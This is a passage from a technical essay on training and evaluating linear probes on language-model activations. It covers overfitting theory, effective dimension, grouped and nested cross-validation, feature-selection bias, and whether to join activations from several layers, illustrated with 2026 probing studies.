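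The weak directions are useful because any two examples are almost perpendicular in them. The probe can therefore correct the score of one training example by adding a small weight along that example's component in these directions, which hardly affects any other training example. New examples are also almost perpendicular to these components, so the corrections barely change their scores.

The weak directions also act as a ridge penalty on the strong ones. The minimum-norm solution contains the matrix XXᵀ, which is the sum of a strong-direction part and a weak-direction part. If there are far more weak directions than examples, the weak-direction part is close to T times the identity matrix, where T is the total variance in the weak directions. The weights on the strong directions are then close to those from ridge regression with λ = T/n, even though the probe was fitted without an explicit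 penalty.

To make this precise, Bartlett and colleagues remove the k strongest directions and describe the rest with two numbers:

r_k = (s_{k+1} + s_{k+2} + …) / s_{k+1}

R_k = (s_{k+1} + s_{k+2} + …)² / (s²_{k+1} + s²_{k+2} + …)

Both equal the number of remaining directions if those all have the same variance, and are smaller otherwise. The theorem takes k to be the smallest number for which r_k is at least a constant times n. The error due to label noise is then, up to constant factors,

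σ²(k/n + n/R_k)

The first term is the error from fitting noise in the k strong directions, as in ordinary regression with k features. The second is the error from fitting the remaining noise with the weak directions. To preserve the signal, the total variance divided by s₁ must also be small compared with n.

Suppose 1,000 examples have activations with variance 1 in each of 10 directions and variance 0.001 in each of 100,000 others. Then k/n and n/R_k are both 0.01, so fitting the noise perfectly adds only a few percent of σ² to the squared error on new examples, if we ignore the constants. The implicit penalty is λ = 100/1,000 = 0.1, which shrinks the weights on the 10 high-variance directions by about 9%.

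Benign overfitting can fail in several ways. With only 1,500 weak directions instead of 100,000, n/R_k is 0.67, and the weak directions can no longer absorb the noise without harming predictions. If the weak directions together have too much variance, the implicit penalty shrinks the signal too much, as in the two-class example with 50,000 equal directions. The variances can also decay too fast. If sᵢ falls as i^(−1.5) indefinitely, r_k grows only in proportion to k, so k has to be a fixed multiple of n, and the noise adds a constant share of σ² to the error however many examples one collects. A small amount of equal variance in very many additional directions can restore benign overfitting.

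### A single strong direction

Real concepts may lie along one of the directions in which activations vary most. Li and Sonthalia (2026), in *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression*, analyse this case with a spiked covariance, where one direction, the spike, has more variance than the rest, which all have the same variance. They let d/n grow and track the excess error, which is the error on new examples beyond the noise in their labels. Overfitting is benign if the excess error goes to zero, tempered if it settles at a positive value and catastrophic if it grows without limit.

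Give every direction a variance of 1, and the spike an additional variance of q. If the quantity to predict depends only on the position along the spike, with a coefficient of 1, their formula for d > n simplifies to

excess error = (1 − n/d)(1 + q) / (1 + qn/d)² + σ² / (d/n − 1)

Overfitting is tempered when q is constant, catastrophic when q increases along with d/n but more slowly than (d/n)², and benign when q increases faster than (d/n)². Making the useful direction stronger can therefore turn tempered overfitting catastrophic before it becomes benign, a result Li and Sonthalia call surprising.

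Much of the surprise comes from the scale used to measure error. The variance of the target is 1 + q, so a stronger spike also means there is more variance to predict. The table shows both the error and its share of that variance for d/n = 100 and no label noise.

| Additional variance of the spike (q) | Excess error | Share of the variance the probe fails to predict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 97% |
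| 100 | 25 | 25% |
| 10,000 | 0.97 | 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.000001% |

The probe gets steadily better relative to what it has to predict, and it beats always predicting zero even in the catastrophic case. In the tempered case with constant q, the probe ends up no better than predicting zero. The share is the better guide for a classifier, because its labels stay at +1 and −1 however much the activations vary.

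If the label depends only on directions perpendicular to the spike, overfitting is tempered, and the excess error approaches that of always predicting zero. Li and Sonthalia also consider labels that depend on the spike and on the other variation with different coefficients, so no linear function of the activations is exactly right. In this case, overfitting is never benign when training and test data come from the same source.

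### Effective dimension

All of these results depend on how the variance is distributed over directions, which d does not reveal. One common summary is the participation ratio,

PR = (Σ sᵢ)² / Σ sᵢ²

which is R_k with k = 0. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) describes it as the number of equally active dimensions that would reproduce the same spectrum. It equals d if all directions have the same variance and 1 if only one direction varies at all.

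In language models, the participation ratio of the activations can be far below d. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, measured activations in 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, after removing the direction associated with the predicted token. On prompts that call for a one-token answer, the participation ratio was below ten and did not grow with the width of the model. Guda also found that it depends on how much the prompts require the model to distinguish, so it describes the dataset as well as the model. Small samples also lower the participation ratio. A sample of 100 activations can't have a value above 99, and would give about 97 even if all 4,096 directions had equal variance.

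A few directions with very high variance can dominate the participation ratio. Suppose one of 4,096 directions has a variance of 10,000 and the others each have a variance of 1. The participation ratio is about 2, although the other 4,095 directions hold 29% of the total variance and a probe could use them to fit almost any labels. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) reports that large language models often develop such outliers in individual coordinates. The paper applies the same formula to the energy of each coordinate and notes that a single outlier can bring the result down to 1 at any width.

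The other common definition depends on the ridge penalty:

d_λ = Σ sᵢ / (sᵢ + λ)

Ridge regression keeps a fraction sᵢ/(sᵢ + λ) of the weight that an unpenalised fit would put on direction i. Directions with variance far above λ keep almost all of their weight, and those with variance far below λ keep almost none, so d_λ is the number of directions the probe can effectively use. In the outlier example, d_λ is about 3,724 at λ = 0.1. For a logistic probe, each sᵢ must be multiplied by the average of p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. That factor is at most 1/4, so the same λ leaves fewer usable directions.

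Suppose 50,000 directions have variances of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The participation ratio is then 79, and d_λ is about 10 for λ = 1, 85 for λ = 0.1 and 621 for λ = 0.01. As λ approaches zero, d_λ rises towards 50,000.

### Why correlated activations can escape the bad case

The two-class formula extends to activations with unequal variances. If Σ is the covariance matrix within each class, the difference-of-means probe has

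test accuracy ≈ Φ(‖μ‖² / √(μᵀΣμ + (1/n) Σ sᵢ²))

Here μᵀΣμ measures the noise along the signal's direction, which would remain even with unlimited data. The second term under the root replaces d/n and comes from having only n examples.

If the 50,000 directions have variances 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and a signal of ‖μ‖ = 2 lies along the direction with the largest variance, the sum of the squared variances is 1.6, compared with 50,000 when every direction has variance 1. With 2,000 examples, the second term is then less than 0.001, and accuracy is 97.7% instead of 77%. Even 20 examples, or 2,500 features per example, would give over 97%. This partly explains why some probes do well with far more features than examples.

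But the result depends on which direction carries the signal. Suppose the label shifts activations only along the thousandth direction, again by two standard deviations. The layer still has enough information for 97.7% accuracy, but the difference-of-means probe gets less than 60% with 2,000 examples, because chance differences between the class means in the strongest directions are much larger than the true difference. A low effective dimension therefore helps only if the label signal is large compared with the noise in the strongest directions.

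Outlier coordinates are a practical case of this. If one coordinate has a variance of 10,000 and carries no information about the label, while the other 4,095 each have a variance of 1, the difference-of-means probe's accuracy stays close to 50% with ‖μ‖ = 2 and n = 2,000. Standardising the features raises it to about 95%, even though the participation ratio rises from 2 to about 4,096.

This is compatible with research that finds high-dimensional representations better for learning from few examples. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* reaches that conclusion for classifiers that compare a new example with the average of each class. It also finds that error increases when the signal overlaps with the directions in which a class varies, which is the role of μᵀΣμ in the formula above. *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared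 latent structure* gives an error formula in which the number of examples and the participation ratio appear only as a product, so doubling either has the same effect. The same product appears in Σ sᵢ²/n, which equals the squared total variance divided by n times the participation ratio. A higher participation ratio therefore means less noise in each direction if the total variance is fixed, but more directions mean more total noise if the variance in each direction is fixed, as in the first example.

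Correlation can also help when many features are noisy readings of the same few hidden variables. Hastie and colleagues model this case with a label that depends only on the hidden variables. Each new feature adds information about those variables, and the noise averages out. Once the number of features d exceeds the number of examples n, the error keeps falling as features are added, and at large d/n the minimum-norm fit does better than one with a ridge penalty. With independent features, a well-chosen ridge penalty always gives lower error than the minimum-norm fit.

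It is less clear which of these cases real activations resemble. In *Optimal Representation Size*, Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026) found that the variances in the last layer of Pythia language models roughly follow a power law, and trained sentiment probes on the strongest m directions. With 2,000 labels, probes on models with more pretraining did best with a small m, which suggests that much of the sentiment signal lay in the strong directions. But with about 100 labels, the best m was large again, which they took as a sign that the signal was only weakly aligned with those directions.

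### What the Gaussian models leave out

Nearly all the formulas above assume Gaussian or near-Gaussian activations. Hastie and colleagues defend this assumption with a universality hypothesis, which says that replacing the real features with Gaussian ones of the same covariance leaves the error unchanged. They proved this for features from a random one-layer network but do not expect it to hold for every distribution. *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* (2024) concerns classification problems where universality fails. Gao and colleagues developed a theory of this kind for ridge-penalised probes and compared it with results on real activations.

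*Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models* (2021) gives another justification for treating each class as a Gaussian cluster, citing evidence that the features of deep networks trained as classifiers collapse into well-separated clusters, one per class. But a language model is trained to predict tokens, not to separate honest statements from deceptive ones, so its activations might not form a tidy cluster for either.

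A class may also consist of several clusters. "Harmful" could cover threats, malware and medical misinformation, each of which shifts the activations in its own direction. The difference-of-means probe then learns an average of those shifts, weighted by how often each kind appears in the training set. A single μ can't represent the separate shifts, and the probe may miss almost every example of one kind even when its overall accuracy is high.

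The models also assume that the n examples are independent, which matters a lot for small datasets. Suppose the 2,000 examples in the two-class model are really 200 texts with ten paraphrases each, and that paraphrases of a text have almost the same activation. Averaging over them then barely reduces the noise, so the probe learns only about as much as it would from 200 independent examples. With 5,000 features and ‖μ‖ = 2, its accuracy on new texts is 77% instead of 94%. Testing on a held-out paraphrase of a training text would not reveal this drop, because the paraphrase's noise is already part of w and the probe scores it almost like a training example.

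## Splitting the data so that held-out examples are new

If a researcher shuffles the 2,000 paraphrases of 200 texts and holds out a fifth of them, the difference-of-means probe classifies nearly 100% of the held-out paraphrases correctly, but only 77% of new texts. The held-out set measures accuracy on new texts only if all ten paraphrases of each text stay on the same side of the split.

A held-out example is new only if it has no close relatives in the training set and played no part in any decision about the probe. The following procedure meets both conditions:

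1. Assign every example to a group, meaning a set of examples that share a source, such as one text, prompt or template.
2. Set aside whole groups as a test set, often about a fifth of the data, before looking at any results.
3. Run cross-validation on the remaining groups to choose the layer, the penalty and anything else that is still open.
4. Refit the probe with the chosen settings on everything outside the test set.
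5. Score the test set once.

The last step is the hardest to follow. A researcher who switches layers after a disappointing test score and then tests again is using the test set as a second validation set.

After the test groups have been used for scoring, it makes sense to train the final probe on all the data, including those groups. This leaves no unseen examples for testing the final probe, but *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* explains why this is acceptable for cross-validation. The error estimate applies to the procedure for building the model, and the model built from all the samples is the best one to use, provided that future samples resemble the current ones.

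### Which examples belong together

The most obvious related examples are tokens from the same text. Probing every token of 200 fifty-token texts gives 10,000 activations, but the tokens of each text share its topic, its style and usually its label. The same problem occurs outside language models. A popular practice dataset of handwritten digits has 1,797 images, but the notebook *cross validation grouping* notes that only 13 people wrote them. Shuffling the images puts each writer's digits on both sides of the split, which raises the scores.

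Contrast pairs can instead bias the score downwards. Suppose 1,000 statements each appear once in each class, and the two activations for a statement differ only by the shift due to the label. If both are in the training set, whatever they share cancels out in the difference of means, so the probe finds the right direction almost exactly. With the signal strength used before, ‖μ‖ = 2, it gets 97.7% of new pairs right. Leave-one-out cross-validation trains on all examples but one, tests on that one, and repeats this for every example, so each round splits a pair. The partner left in the training set has nearly the same activation as the test example but the opposite label, which pulls the probe towards the wrong answer. With 5,000 features, the reported accuracy is about 77%, some 20 points too low.

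Statements made from templates are hard to split because they can share either a template or the word that fills it. In the earlier example of 50 city names in ten templates, each statement shares its template with 49 others and its city with nine. Grouping by template tests the probe on new templates with familiar cities, and grouping by city does the reverse. To test both at once, one can train on 40 cities in eight templates (320 statements), test on the other ten cities in the other two templates (20 statements), and drop the 160 that mix old and new. This discards a lot of data, so most people will have to decide which kind of novelty matters for their probe.

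How many independent examples does a grouped dataset contain? If every group has m examples with the same label, and the noise in two examples from one group has correlation ρ, then n examples are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Survey statisticians call the denominator the design effect. The 2,000 paraphrases are worth 200 examples if ρ = 1, about 360 if ρ = 0.5 and about 1,050 if ρ = 0.1. The 10,000 token activations are worth about 930 even if ρ is only 0.2. This number can replace n in the two-class formulas for the difference-of-means probe. It does not apply to contrast pairs, where the shared noise cancels instead of adding up. Since ρ is seldom known in advance, the safe choice is to count groups.

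Published datasets can have many more labelled instances than distinct inputs. In *Anticipating Errors Before Generation*, Kavuri, Elenjical and Varma (2026) trained probes to recognise which mathematical concept a question tests. Their 15,384 labelled instances come from 3,846 questions, each paired with four wrong answers that carry the question's label. In one condition the model is given only the question, so all four instances have the same activation and the probe has 3,846 distinct inputs. A random split would have put identical vectors in the training and test sets, so Kavuri and colleagues kept each question in one fold. For their other dataset, where the labels are students' misconceptions, they kept each topic in one fold. It has 565 instances from 391 questions on 188 narrow topics.

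Generated data should also be split by group, although the groups are harder to see. If a language model wrote the examples, it is natural to group them by the prompt or topic seed used for each batch. Near-duplicates can still appear across batches, as in the spam messages that Tyagi and Heimersheim read, and these should also be grouped together.

### From k-fold to nested cross-validation

The basic form, k-fold cross-validation, divides the data into k parts of about equal size, called folds. Each fold is held out in turn while the probe trains on the other k − 1, and the k scores are averaged. With five folds, each probe trains on 80% of the data, so the average somewhat underestimates how well a probe trained on all the data would do if performance is still improving quickly with more examples. Leave-one-out cross-validation sets k = n, so each probe trains on all but one example. However,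 scikit-learn's *Cross-validation* guide says that its estimate often has high variance and generally recommends five or ten folds.

Plain k-fold can fail badly when one class is rare. The guide gives an example with 45 examples of one class followed by 5 of the other. Splitting them in order into three folds puts all five rare examples in the last fold. AUROC is then undefined on the first two folds, and the probe tested on the third trains on no rare examples. Stratified k-fold fixes this by giving every fold about the same class proportions, here two, two and one of the rare examples. However, it also makes the folds more alike than fresh samples would be, so the spread of their scores understates the real uncertainty.

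Grouped k-fold assigns whole groups to folds instead of single examples. The folds may be unequal in size, and some may lack a class. Stratified grouped k-fold also keeps each group together, but balances the classes across folds as well as it can. If all the positive examples come from three texts, at most three folds can contain any, so getting positives into five folds requires more texts with positive examples.

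With any of these variants, if cross-validation is used to pick the best of 32 layers, the winning layer's score is biased upwards because the layer won partly by chance. Nested cross-validation removes this bias by running one cross-validation inside another. With five outer folds, the researcher holds out each fold in turn, runs a complete inner cross-validation on the other four to choose the layer, refits a probe at that layer on all four, and scores it on the held-out fold. The final estimate is the average of the five scores. Both the inner and outer loops must keep all examples from the same group in one fold.

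The five rounds may well choose different layers, which is fine because the average estimates how well the whole method works, including the choice of layer. Running the inner procedure once more on all the data produces the probe for actual use.

When labels are scarce, nested cross-validation can replace a separate test set. Setting aside a fifth of 100 examples leaves only 20 for testing, which is too few to be much use, whereas the outer loop tests on all 100. However, nested cross-validation requires more computation. The table shows the number of probes to fit, including the final refit, where c is the number of candidate settings.

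| Scheme | Number of fits | With 32 layers and five folds |
|---|---|---|
| k-fold, settings fixed in advance | k + 1 | 6 |
| One training and validation split, c candidates | c + 1 | 33 |
| k-fold, c candidates | ck + 1 | 161 |
| Nested, K outer and k inner folds, c candidates | (K + 1)(ck + 1) | 966 |

Stratifying or grouping the folds doesn't change these numbers. Trying ten penalties at each of the 32 layers raises the last figure to 9,606. The computation is still manageable, because the language model has to process each text only once, and fitting a linear probe to a few hundred stored activations is quick.

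### Every learned step belongs inside the training fold

Several steps besides fitting the weights usually depend on the data. Standardisation uses the mean and standard deviation of each feature. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions in which the activations vary most and uses them in place of the original features. Feature selection ranks the features, and a layer sweep picks the best-performing layer. In each round of cross-validation, one should make these estimates and choices using only the training folds, then apply them unchanged to the held-out fold. The scikit-learn guide recommends combining the steps and the classifier in a single pipeline object, which does this automatically.

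Standardisation and PCA ignore the labels, so fitting them on all the data usually leaks little. The leak matters most when the held-out groups differ from the training groups. For example, if the activations from a held-out template have an unusual mean, statistics computed on all the data would partly correct for it, but that correction wouldn't be available when a deployed probe is applied to a new template.

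Feature selection uses the labels, so doing it before splitting the data can make a probe look accurate even when the features carry no information about the labels. Suppose 200 examples each have 50,000 features, about as many as one gets by joining all the layers of a small model. The features are pure noise and the labels are random, 100 positive and 100 negative, so every probe's true accuracy is 50%. Someone ranks the features by the gap between their class averages, using all 200 examples, keeps the 100 with the largest gaps, and only then runs cross-validation.

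With 100 examples per class, chance alone gives the gap between class means in a unit-variance feature a standard deviation of √(1/100 + 1/100) = 0.14. The 100 features with the largest gaps are the top 0.2% of 50,000, so their gaps are all at least 3.09 standard deviations from zero and average about 3.4, or 0.48. Each feature separates the classes only weakly, but combining 100 independent ones separates them well. Half the gap corresponds to μ in each coordinate, and the squares sum to about 5.7, so the apparent signal strength is √5.7 = 2.4 and the implied accuracy is Φ(2.4), or about 99%. Ten-fold cross-validation of a difference-of-means probe on the selected features would give an accuracy of about 98%.

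Cross-validation does not catch the error because the features were chosen using all 200 examples, including the held-out ones. The selected gaps therefore appear in the held-out examples but not in new data. Repeating the selection inside each fold, using only the training examples, lowers the score to 50%. Real features are correlated, so 50,000 of them give fewer independent chances for a gap to arise by luck, and the inflation is usually smaller. Measuring how much smaller still requires selecting the features inside each fold.

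Choosing a layer is a milder version of the same mistake. Suppose a model has 80 layers, a probe on any of them would be right 70% of the time, and the researcher reports the best score on 200 validation examples. Each score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/200), or 3.2 percentage points. The largest of 80 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score would be about 78%. Probes on neighbouring layers tend to make the same mistakes because the activations are similar, which brings the best score closer to 70%. If the errors of any two probes had a correlation of 0.8, the best score would be about 73.5%. With 2,000 validation examples and independent errors, it would be about 72.5%.

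The chosen probe is as good as any of the others, but its measured score is wrong. It would score about 70% on an untouched test set.

### The evidence from gene expression

Biologists ran into this problem two decades ago, when they began to classify tumours from thousands of gene measurements on a few dozen patients. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, reanalysed a colon dataset with 62 tissue samples and 2,000 genes. They first selected genes using all the samples and then cross-validated, which gave an error as low as 6.5% with three genes. The error was about 15% for classifiers with more than seven genes when they repeated the selection inside each of ten folds.

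They then shuffled the labels, which removed any real relationship between the genes and the labels. A support vector machine on 128 selected genes still had a leave-one-out error close to zero, averaged over 20 shuffles. When they selected the genes inside the folds instead, the estimated error was between 40% and 45%, about what guessing would give. This repeats the 50,000-feature example on real measurements, and the correlations among those measurements evidently did not prevent the leak.

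Ambroise and McLachlan also warn that the sets of genes selected in different folds will generally have only a few genes in common. This instability is better taken as a sign that the data provide little evidence about which features matter, though researchers sometimes see it as a reason to fix the selection beforehand.

Tuning a setting usually does less harm than selecting features, but it still does a lot of harm when samples are very small. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, simulated datasets with 40 samples and 6,000 noise features. They tuned one classifier's shrinkage setting by ten-fold cross-validation and reported the lowest error found. This estimate averaged 37.8%, although the true error was 50%. For a support vector machine with two tuned settings, the average was 41.7%. In more than a fifth of the datasets,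 the estimate was over 20 points too low.

Nested cross-validation gave an average error estimate of 54.2% for the first classifier. Varma and Simon attribute the slight overestimate to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but that can't be the cause for pure noise, where the true error is 50% at any sample size. A more likely cause is that holding out one sample leaves its class with 19 training samples and the other class with 20, which biases the classifier towards the larger class.

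With more data and fewer features, the bias shrinks further. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, compared tuning only two settings outside and inside the folds on 13 benchmark datasets, most with a few hundred examples and none with more than 60 features. Tuning outside gave a lower estimated error on all 13, by between 0.02 and 1.19 percentage points. A bias that small is acceptable for checking whether a classifier works, but it is a problem for comparing methods, because the gaps between good methods were often just as small.

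The biased protocol they describe often begins with a "preliminary study", in which someone hand-tunes the settings on all the data. The equivalent for probes is to plot accuracy against layer for the whole dataset, notice a peak around layer 18, and then run a careful cross-validation at that layer. Choosing the layer based on work on a different dataset avoids this bias.

### Good and poor practice in 2026

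*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) shows how to keep held-out examples new with only 450 labelled prompts. The prompts come from XSTest, a benchmark that matches alarming but harmless requests with dangerous ones in similar words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". Tsatsos merged its 18 prompt types into eight groups, each containing a safe type and its unsafe counterpart, and held out one group at a time. For each held-out group, an inner loop over the other seven chose the layer. For a model with 32 layers, this means 8 × (32 × 7 + 1) = 1,800 fits. The inner fits were difference-of-means probes, which take almost no compute to fit.

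The chosen layer ranged from 12 to 23 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 27 to 45 in Qwen2.5-14B. Tsatsos repeated the analysis with each model's layer fixed at the median of the chosen ones and got similar results. This check leaks slightly because every prompt had influenced the median, but the nested result does not depend on it.

In their study of misconceptions, Kavuri and colleagues grouped the folds properly and standardised the features with training-fold statistics. But they tried every layer (27 to 43, depending on the model) and reported the best layer's score on the same folds they had used to choose it.

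In one control, they trained probes to predict which of four answer letters is correct before the model has seen the answers, which should be impossible. Guessing on 1,869 questions gives an expected accuracy of 25% with a standard error of one percentage point, so the best of about 30 independent layers would reach about 27% by chance. The best layer scored between 26.4% and 27.5% in five of the six models, and 29.1% in the sixth. Choosing the best layer is therefore enough to explain most of the apparent success on this task.

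Choosing the best layer can't account for the main finding of Kavuri and colleagues. Their probes identified the right misconception out of 23 in 41% to 47% of cases, while always naming the most common one would be right in 9.6%. That gap is more than 30 points, and choosing the best layer might add four to seven points if the layers' errors were independent, depending on whether one counts instances or topics, and less if they are correlated. It could easily account for differences of one to three points, such as those in most models between giving the model the question alone and giving it the question with a wrong answer. Kavuri and colleagues treat such small differences as within the variation between folds.

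### When one fixed split is enough

A single split into training, validation and test sets is simpler than cross-validation and, with enough data, just as reliable. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* describes separate training and test samples as the ideal, as long as both are large and diverse enough to be representative. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict, before a model began to answer, whether it would solve a problem. They chose the layer, the token position and one of eight penalty strengths on validation data, then scored the test set once. The main text mentions five-fold cross-validation and the appendix a single 20% validation set, but neither procedure used the test set to make these choices. With 6,000 training, 1,500 validation and 5,000 test problems for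 the MATH benchmark, cross-validation would have added little.

Their coding benchmark, LiveCodeBench, left only 114 problems for validation. Because the probe was chosen from hundreds of combinations, its validation score must have been inflated, and a different 114 problems might have led to a different layer. A small validation set makes for a worse choice of probe, but the score on the 341 test problems is still unbiased.

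A validation set is unnecessary if there is nothing to choose. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, which studies the same problem in chemistry, notes that selection bias may be negligible when there is no selection or only a few stable models to compare. Someone who fixes the layer and the penalty in advance, as Tyagi and Heimersheim did with C = 1, has nothing to select. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, came close to this when it compared ways of pooling tokens, taking its layers from earlier work and tuning only the penalty. It tried four values on five folds of the training data, for a total of 21 fits per probe including the final one.

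A fixed split also suits tests that should differ from the training data in a particular way. Lugoloobi and colleagues split the coding problems by date, based on when each model came out, to avoid testing on problems that were in the model's own training data. Tsatsos trained on all of XSTest and tested on 2,474 prompts from two other benchmarks. Shuffling these sources together and cross-validating would have measured performance on sources already seen in training rather than transfer to new ones.

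The number of groups matters more here than the number of examples. Cross-validation tests the probe on all eight of XSTest's groups. A single split would hold out only one or two, so the score would depend heavily on whether those groups contained, for example, figures of speech or questions about historical events.

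## Choosing which activations to feed the probe

Giving a probe fewer input features leaves less room for overfitting, but it can also leave out the signal. One layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 features, and joining all layers gives 135,168. PCA can reduce a layer to a few hundred features or fewer, and a researcher with an SAE can keep just the 16 latents that differ most between the classes.

| Input | Features (d) | Effect on the signal | Effect on overfitting |
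|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | A few thousand | Loses anything found only in other layers | Moderate risk, plus some bias from picking the layer |
| All layers joined | Tens or hundreds of thousands | Keeps everything, much of it many times over | More noise to fit, so the penalty must be stronger |
| PCA projection | Often 10 to 512 | Loses any signal in low-variance directions | Lower risk if components are far fewer than examples |
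| Selected SAE latents or neurons | Often 16 to 1,024 | Loses whatever the selected ones miss | Fewer weights to fit, but the selection can itself overfit |

### When joining layers helps

Joining layers can raise accuracy, lower it or leave it unchanged. In the two-class model used earlier, a difference-of-means probe on 5,000 features, with ‖μ‖ = 2 and 2,000 training examples, classifies 94% of new examples correctly. Suppose those features come from one layer, and the researcher joins ten layers of that size. If every layer has the same signal and its own independent noise, much of the noise averages out and accuracy rises to nearly 100%. If one layer has the signal and the other nine have only noise, accuracy falls to 77%. If the ten layers are exact copies, accuracy stays at 94%. Real layers fall between these cases, since neighbouring layers are similar but not identical.

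Joining layers also weakens the ridge penalty. With ten identical layers, the probe can reach the same score with a tenth of the weight on each copy, which makes the squared length of the weight vector ten times smaller. λ must then be ten times larger to give the same probe. Comparing one layer with all layers at the same λ therefore changes the strength of regularisation as well as the input.

### A probe with up to 737 features per example

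Sun and colleagues trained their probes on activations from all layers and still got good results with 900 training examples. Their benchmark has 18 kinds of task. Three require a chain of dependent steps, and the main probes used the other 15, which include arithmetic, dating historical events and predicting the output of code. Each kind has three difficulty levels, with 20 training and 50 test tasks per level, which gives the 900 training tasks and 2,250 test tasks. A task is labelled as needing a tool if the model fails it without one, so the labels differ between models.

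The probe for each task was a ridge-penalised logistic regression. Its input was the activations from every layer at the last token before the model began to answer, joined into one vector and standardised. The table gives the AUROC on the test tasks. Every column except the last uses 900 training examples.

| Model | Features, all layers | All layers | Middle layer | Last layer | All layers, weakest penalty | All layers, 90 examples |
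|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59,392 | 0.894 | 0.835 | 0.863 | 0.863 | 0.813 |
| Qwen3-4B | 94,720 | 0.948 | 0.916 | 0.893 | 0.936 | 0.894 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 135,168 | 0.927 | 0.894 | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.823 |
| Qwen3-14B | 209,920 | 0.957 | 0.920 | 0.929 | 0.947 | 0.882 |
| Qwen3-32B | 332,800 | 0.952 | 0.921 | 0.916 | 0.935 | 0.887 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 663,552 | 0.936 | 0.912 | 0.908 | 0.915 | 0.826 |

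The weakest penalty was the scikit-learn default, C = 1 (a λ of about 0.001 here). With at least 66 features per example, a probe with this penalty almost certainly fits every training label, yet its test AUROC was between 0.863 and 0.947. A stronger penalty raised the AUROC by 0.010 to 0.031, depending on the model. The study's default, C = 0.0001 (a λ of about 11), was the best of the six values tried or within 0.001 of it on every model. A penalty ten times stronger than that lowered the AUROC by 0.002 to 0.022.

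A λ of 11 is large, but it suits the high variance of this input. Each standardised feature has a variance of 1, so the smallest of these inputs has a total variance of 59,392. The 900 training examples can vary in at most 899 directions, so the variance per direction averages at least 66 and is much higher in the strongest ones. Sun and colleagues compared the penalties on the test tasks, which makes the best score slightly optimistic, but this matters little here because the top two scores were never more than 0.007 apart.

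Even 90 examples gave an AUROC of 0.813 to 0.894, with 660 to 7,373 features per example. The penalty, as well as the lack of data, may have limited these probes, because cutting n to a tenth raised λ to about 111 if C stayed at its default. Sun and colleagues also trained separate probes on the 180 training tasks from the three environments with chained steps. On the 450 test tasks from those environments, the AUROC ranged from 0.804 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.966 for Qwen3-4B.

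Probes trained on all layers joined beat the better of the two single-layer probes by 0.024 to 0.033 on every model. This is the best evidence for joining layers, but Sun and colleagues tried only the middle and last layers on their own, and another layer might have done better. The single-layer probes may also have been over-regularised. The paper describes C = 0.0001 as the default throughout. If the single-layer probes used it too, they had 29 to 81 times fewer features under the same penalty, which is much too strong if one layer resembles another. Making the joined probe's penalty ten times stronger lowered its score by up to 0.022, so over-regularisation could explain part of the gap. Tuning the penalty separately for each choice of layers would show how much.

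Other comparisons are less favourable to joined layers. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), linear probes on all layers performed about as well as probes on one layer, four-fifths of the way through the model. On one of the paper's two tasks, small neural networks did worse with all layers than with one. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) tested linear probes at four depths and found that joining three adjacent layers lowered the mean AUROC from 0.964 to 0.956 and the lowest from 0.948 to 0.921. The probes were trained with the same learning rate and number of passes on both inputs, and the larger input may have needed different settings.

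Using activations from all layers takes little computing time. Sun and colleagues read them and applied the probe in less than 0.7 milliseconds per task, even on the 70-billion-parameter model.

### What the tool-use training and test tasks share

The same 15 programs generated the training and test tasks. The test questions are new, but each comes from one of 45 combinations of environment and difficulty that also appear in training. A probe could score well by learning that arithmetic with numbers in the trillions needs a calculator and that events from invented histories need a search.

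Difficulty alone would not explain the probes' scores. Judging by how often each model fails without tools at each level, a classifier that knew only a task's difficulty would reach an AUROC of about 0.69 to 0.78. The probes did much better, and they also scored between 0.831 and 0.956 within a single difficulty level. But a probe can still use the environment within a level. If a model solves every easy calendar question and no easy hashing question, the probe only has to tell the two kinds of question apart. A useful baseline would be a table of the model's training success rate for each of the 45 combinations of environment and difficulty, but Sun and colleagues do not report this baseline.

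Sun and colleagues trained a second probe on Qwen3-4B to tell easy tasks from hard ones, and used each probe to decide when the model should call a tool. At a threshold where the number of calls was similar, the model answered 84.8% of tasks correctly with the original probe, using 0.456 calls per task, and 82.2% with the difficulty probe, using 0.469. Labels based on the model's own failures therefore seem to add information beyond task difficulty. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show that the original probe is independent of superficial signs of difficulty.

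They also tested on new environments. The 15 environments fall into three categories of five, and in each category they trained on three environments and tested on all five. The resulting trade-off between accuracy and tool calls was close to that of the original probe. However, three of the five test environments had been used in training, so a ten-point drop in accuracy on the two new ones would have lowered the average by only four points. Scores for the new environments alone would have been a much stronger test.

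A harder test applied the Qwen3-4B probe, without retraining, to six question-answering datasets from outside the benchmark. Its AUROC was 0.675 to 0.803, compared with 0.948 on the original test tasks. Probes trained on half of each new dataset scored 0.640 to 0.835, only 0.03 higher on average. Much of the drop may therefore come from the new questions being harder to classify, although the new probes had at most 250 training examples. The original probe clearly learned something that transfers to other datasets, but its AUROC on an unfamiliar kind of task is likely to be below 0.95.

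### Projecting onto principal components

Keeping only the first k principal components is similar to applying a ridge penalty, except that it removes low-variance directions entirely instead of shrinking their weights.

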